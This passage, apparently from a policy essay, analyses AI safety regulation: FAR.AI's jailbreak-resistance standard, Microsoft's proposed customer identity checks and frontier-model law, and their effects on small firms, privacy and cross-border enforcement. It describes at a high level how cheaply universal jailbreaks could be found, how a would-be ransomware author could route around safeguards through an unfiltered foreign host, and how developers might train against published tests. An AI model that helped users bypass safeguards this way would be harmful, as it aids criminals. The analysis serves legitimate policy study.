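Before the law, anyone with FAR.AI's toolkit could find a universal jailbreak for company B's model for about $58. Company B has since improved its safeguards to meet the standard, and the same search would now cost at least $14,200. The user then applies for company B's special access for security researchers, but abandons the application when company B asks for identification and an employer.

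Company C operates in a country that has not joined the scheme. It hosts a capable open-weight model without filters, charges $20 a month and accepts anonymous payment. If all three models can do the job, the cheapest route to the ransomware costs

min($14,200, $14,200, $20) = $20.

For this user, the improvement at company B has achieved nothing. It still has some value, because other users will not find company C, will not trust it with their money, or will need a more capable model than it offers.

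The scheme might also reach company C indirectly. If company C rents processors from an American cloud provider, that provider would have to check company C and look for signs of serious misuse. The provider could then demand filters or end the contract. Nobody in the scheme would have this leverage if company C owned its processors.

Microsoft wants countries to agree on common minimum checks so that criminals cannot exploit differences between national rules. The common rules would cover when to examine a customer more closely, how to verify owners and what records to keep. Countries would also accept each other's model tests where the methods were equivalent, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test in every country.

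This gives countries that already want such rules a reason to coordinate, but it may not attract the countries whose participation matters most. The News International describes the proposed checks as part of a wider effort to limit China's access to advanced AI. Chinese companies develop some of the best open-weight models, and their government has little reason to join a scheme also meant to restrict those companies' access to computing power. Governments would be more likely to agree on a narrower set of checks against terrorists and criminals, kept separate from export policy.

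FAR.AI's standard needs less cooperation. Anyone with access to a model can test it, wherever the developer is based, and publish the result. A poor score could embarrass a foreign company or drive away customers abroad. For an open-weight model, though, a good score would apply only to copies whose users left the safeguards in place.

### Small firms and large ones

Building safeguards that pass FAR.AI's test costs far more than running the test, though FAR.AI says later developers can copy existing methods. Copying should save a small company a lot of research, but the company would still need engineers to install and maintain several layers of defence, and computing power to run them on every request.

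Customer checks add another fixed cost. If verifying identities and reviewing alerts takes five employees at $150,000 each, the checks cost $750,000 a year. That would be trivial for Microsoft, but it would take 15 per cent of an annual revenue of $5 million at a smaller company. Microsoft proposes that large providers share their tools with smaller ones. This would reduce the cost, but small companies would then depend on competitors for part of their legal compliance.

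Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, argues that the company's campaign looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft has a stake in the outcome because it sells cloud computing and AI models and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. It also wants governments to build on existing industry practices, and the companies with the most developed practices are mostly large.

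Microsoft accepts that regulation could entrench large companies, including itself. According to *Microsoft Asks Congress to Let the Government Halt Dangerous AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), it responds that the biggest firms can bend voluntary standards even more easily than laws enforced by regulators and courts. KBY Technologies reports that Smith proposes public funding, objective officials and judicial review to address the danger that companies will capture their regulator.

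The first reply is a persuasive argument against relying on voluntary standards, but it doesn't show that this particular law would be fair. Some details count in Microsoft's favour. Limiting government tests to frontier models puts most of the burden on large developers, and Constantin reports Smith's suggestion that the largest computing projects might eventually belong in a national laboratory instead of a company like Microsoft. The customer checks deserve more suspicion, because they could apply to many smaller cloud companies that compete with Microsoft and have no frontier model to test.

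FAR.AI has less commercial interest in the result, but its method also favours the leaders in one respect. It bases the standard on deployed defences, so Anthropic and OpenAI helped to set the level by deploying theirs and could keep it low by not deploying better ones. Competition makes this unlikely while customers and governments pay attention to safeguards.

### What people lose when they identify themselves

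A dissident may want to ask a model about surveillance software without leaving a name, and a journalist may need to investigate a weapons programme. Both have good reasons to fear a record that connects their identity with their questions, especially if a government can demand it. A chatbot company that holds passports and private conversations would also be a very attractive target for data thieves.

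The proponents' main answer is that checks should depend on risk, and that most people would never seek access that requires one. How well this protects them depends on which kinds of access governments decide should require a check. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists five steps from Microsoft, including that cloud providers know the customers "who are accessing AI models". Read literally, that is much broader than the white paper's focus on frontier-scale computing and high-risk capabilities.

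Even a rule that requires identity checks only for high-risk work could cover many people, depending on what counts as high-risk. Suppose a provider has 10 million users, and 2 per cent of them do some kind of security work. If the provider treats all that work as high-risk, 200,000 people must identify themselves, nearly all of them innocent. If it checks only the tenth of that group who want help writing working attacks, the number falls to 20,000. The second rule is much easier to justify, but it relies on filters that often fail to tell the two kinds of work apart.

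Providers could reduce the harm from identity checks by having an independent service do them. The service would confirm that a customer is a real person with a suitable job, and give the provider a code instead of a name. It could issue the same code if the person applied again, so the provider could still enforce a ban. The service would still know who everyone was, and a court could order it to reveal a name, so this arrangement protects users much better from a careless provider than from a hostile government.

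### Standards that age

Developers can train their models against FAR.AI's published list of techniques, and a pass will then be weaker evidence of how well a model handles new techniques. FAR.AI plans to test each major new model and revise the standard as attacks and defences improve. It also keeps some attacks private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare only for the test.

Revisions create a problem for anyone who makes the standard compulsory. A purchasing contract that names version 1.0 could soon require too little. If it requires whichever version is current, a private non-profit can change a supplier's legal obligations by publishing an update. To address this, a government could review each new version and give suppliers a few months to comply, but attackers could exploit the delay.

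Laws also become outdated. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed threshold can miss models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover. Microsoft proposes that lawmakers give officials flexible powers in advance to tighten requirements as risks change. This would let officials respond faster than a fixed threshold allows, but it would also make it easier for them to act without clear rules, which Smith had criticised in July.

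Microsoft hopes that Congress will pass a law in the first half of 2027. That looks unlikely, because the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto even a bipartisan bill, according to a Financial Times report that KBY Technologies cites. FAR.AI's standard doesn't depend on Congress, since any large customer can already ask a provider for its test results before signing a contract.
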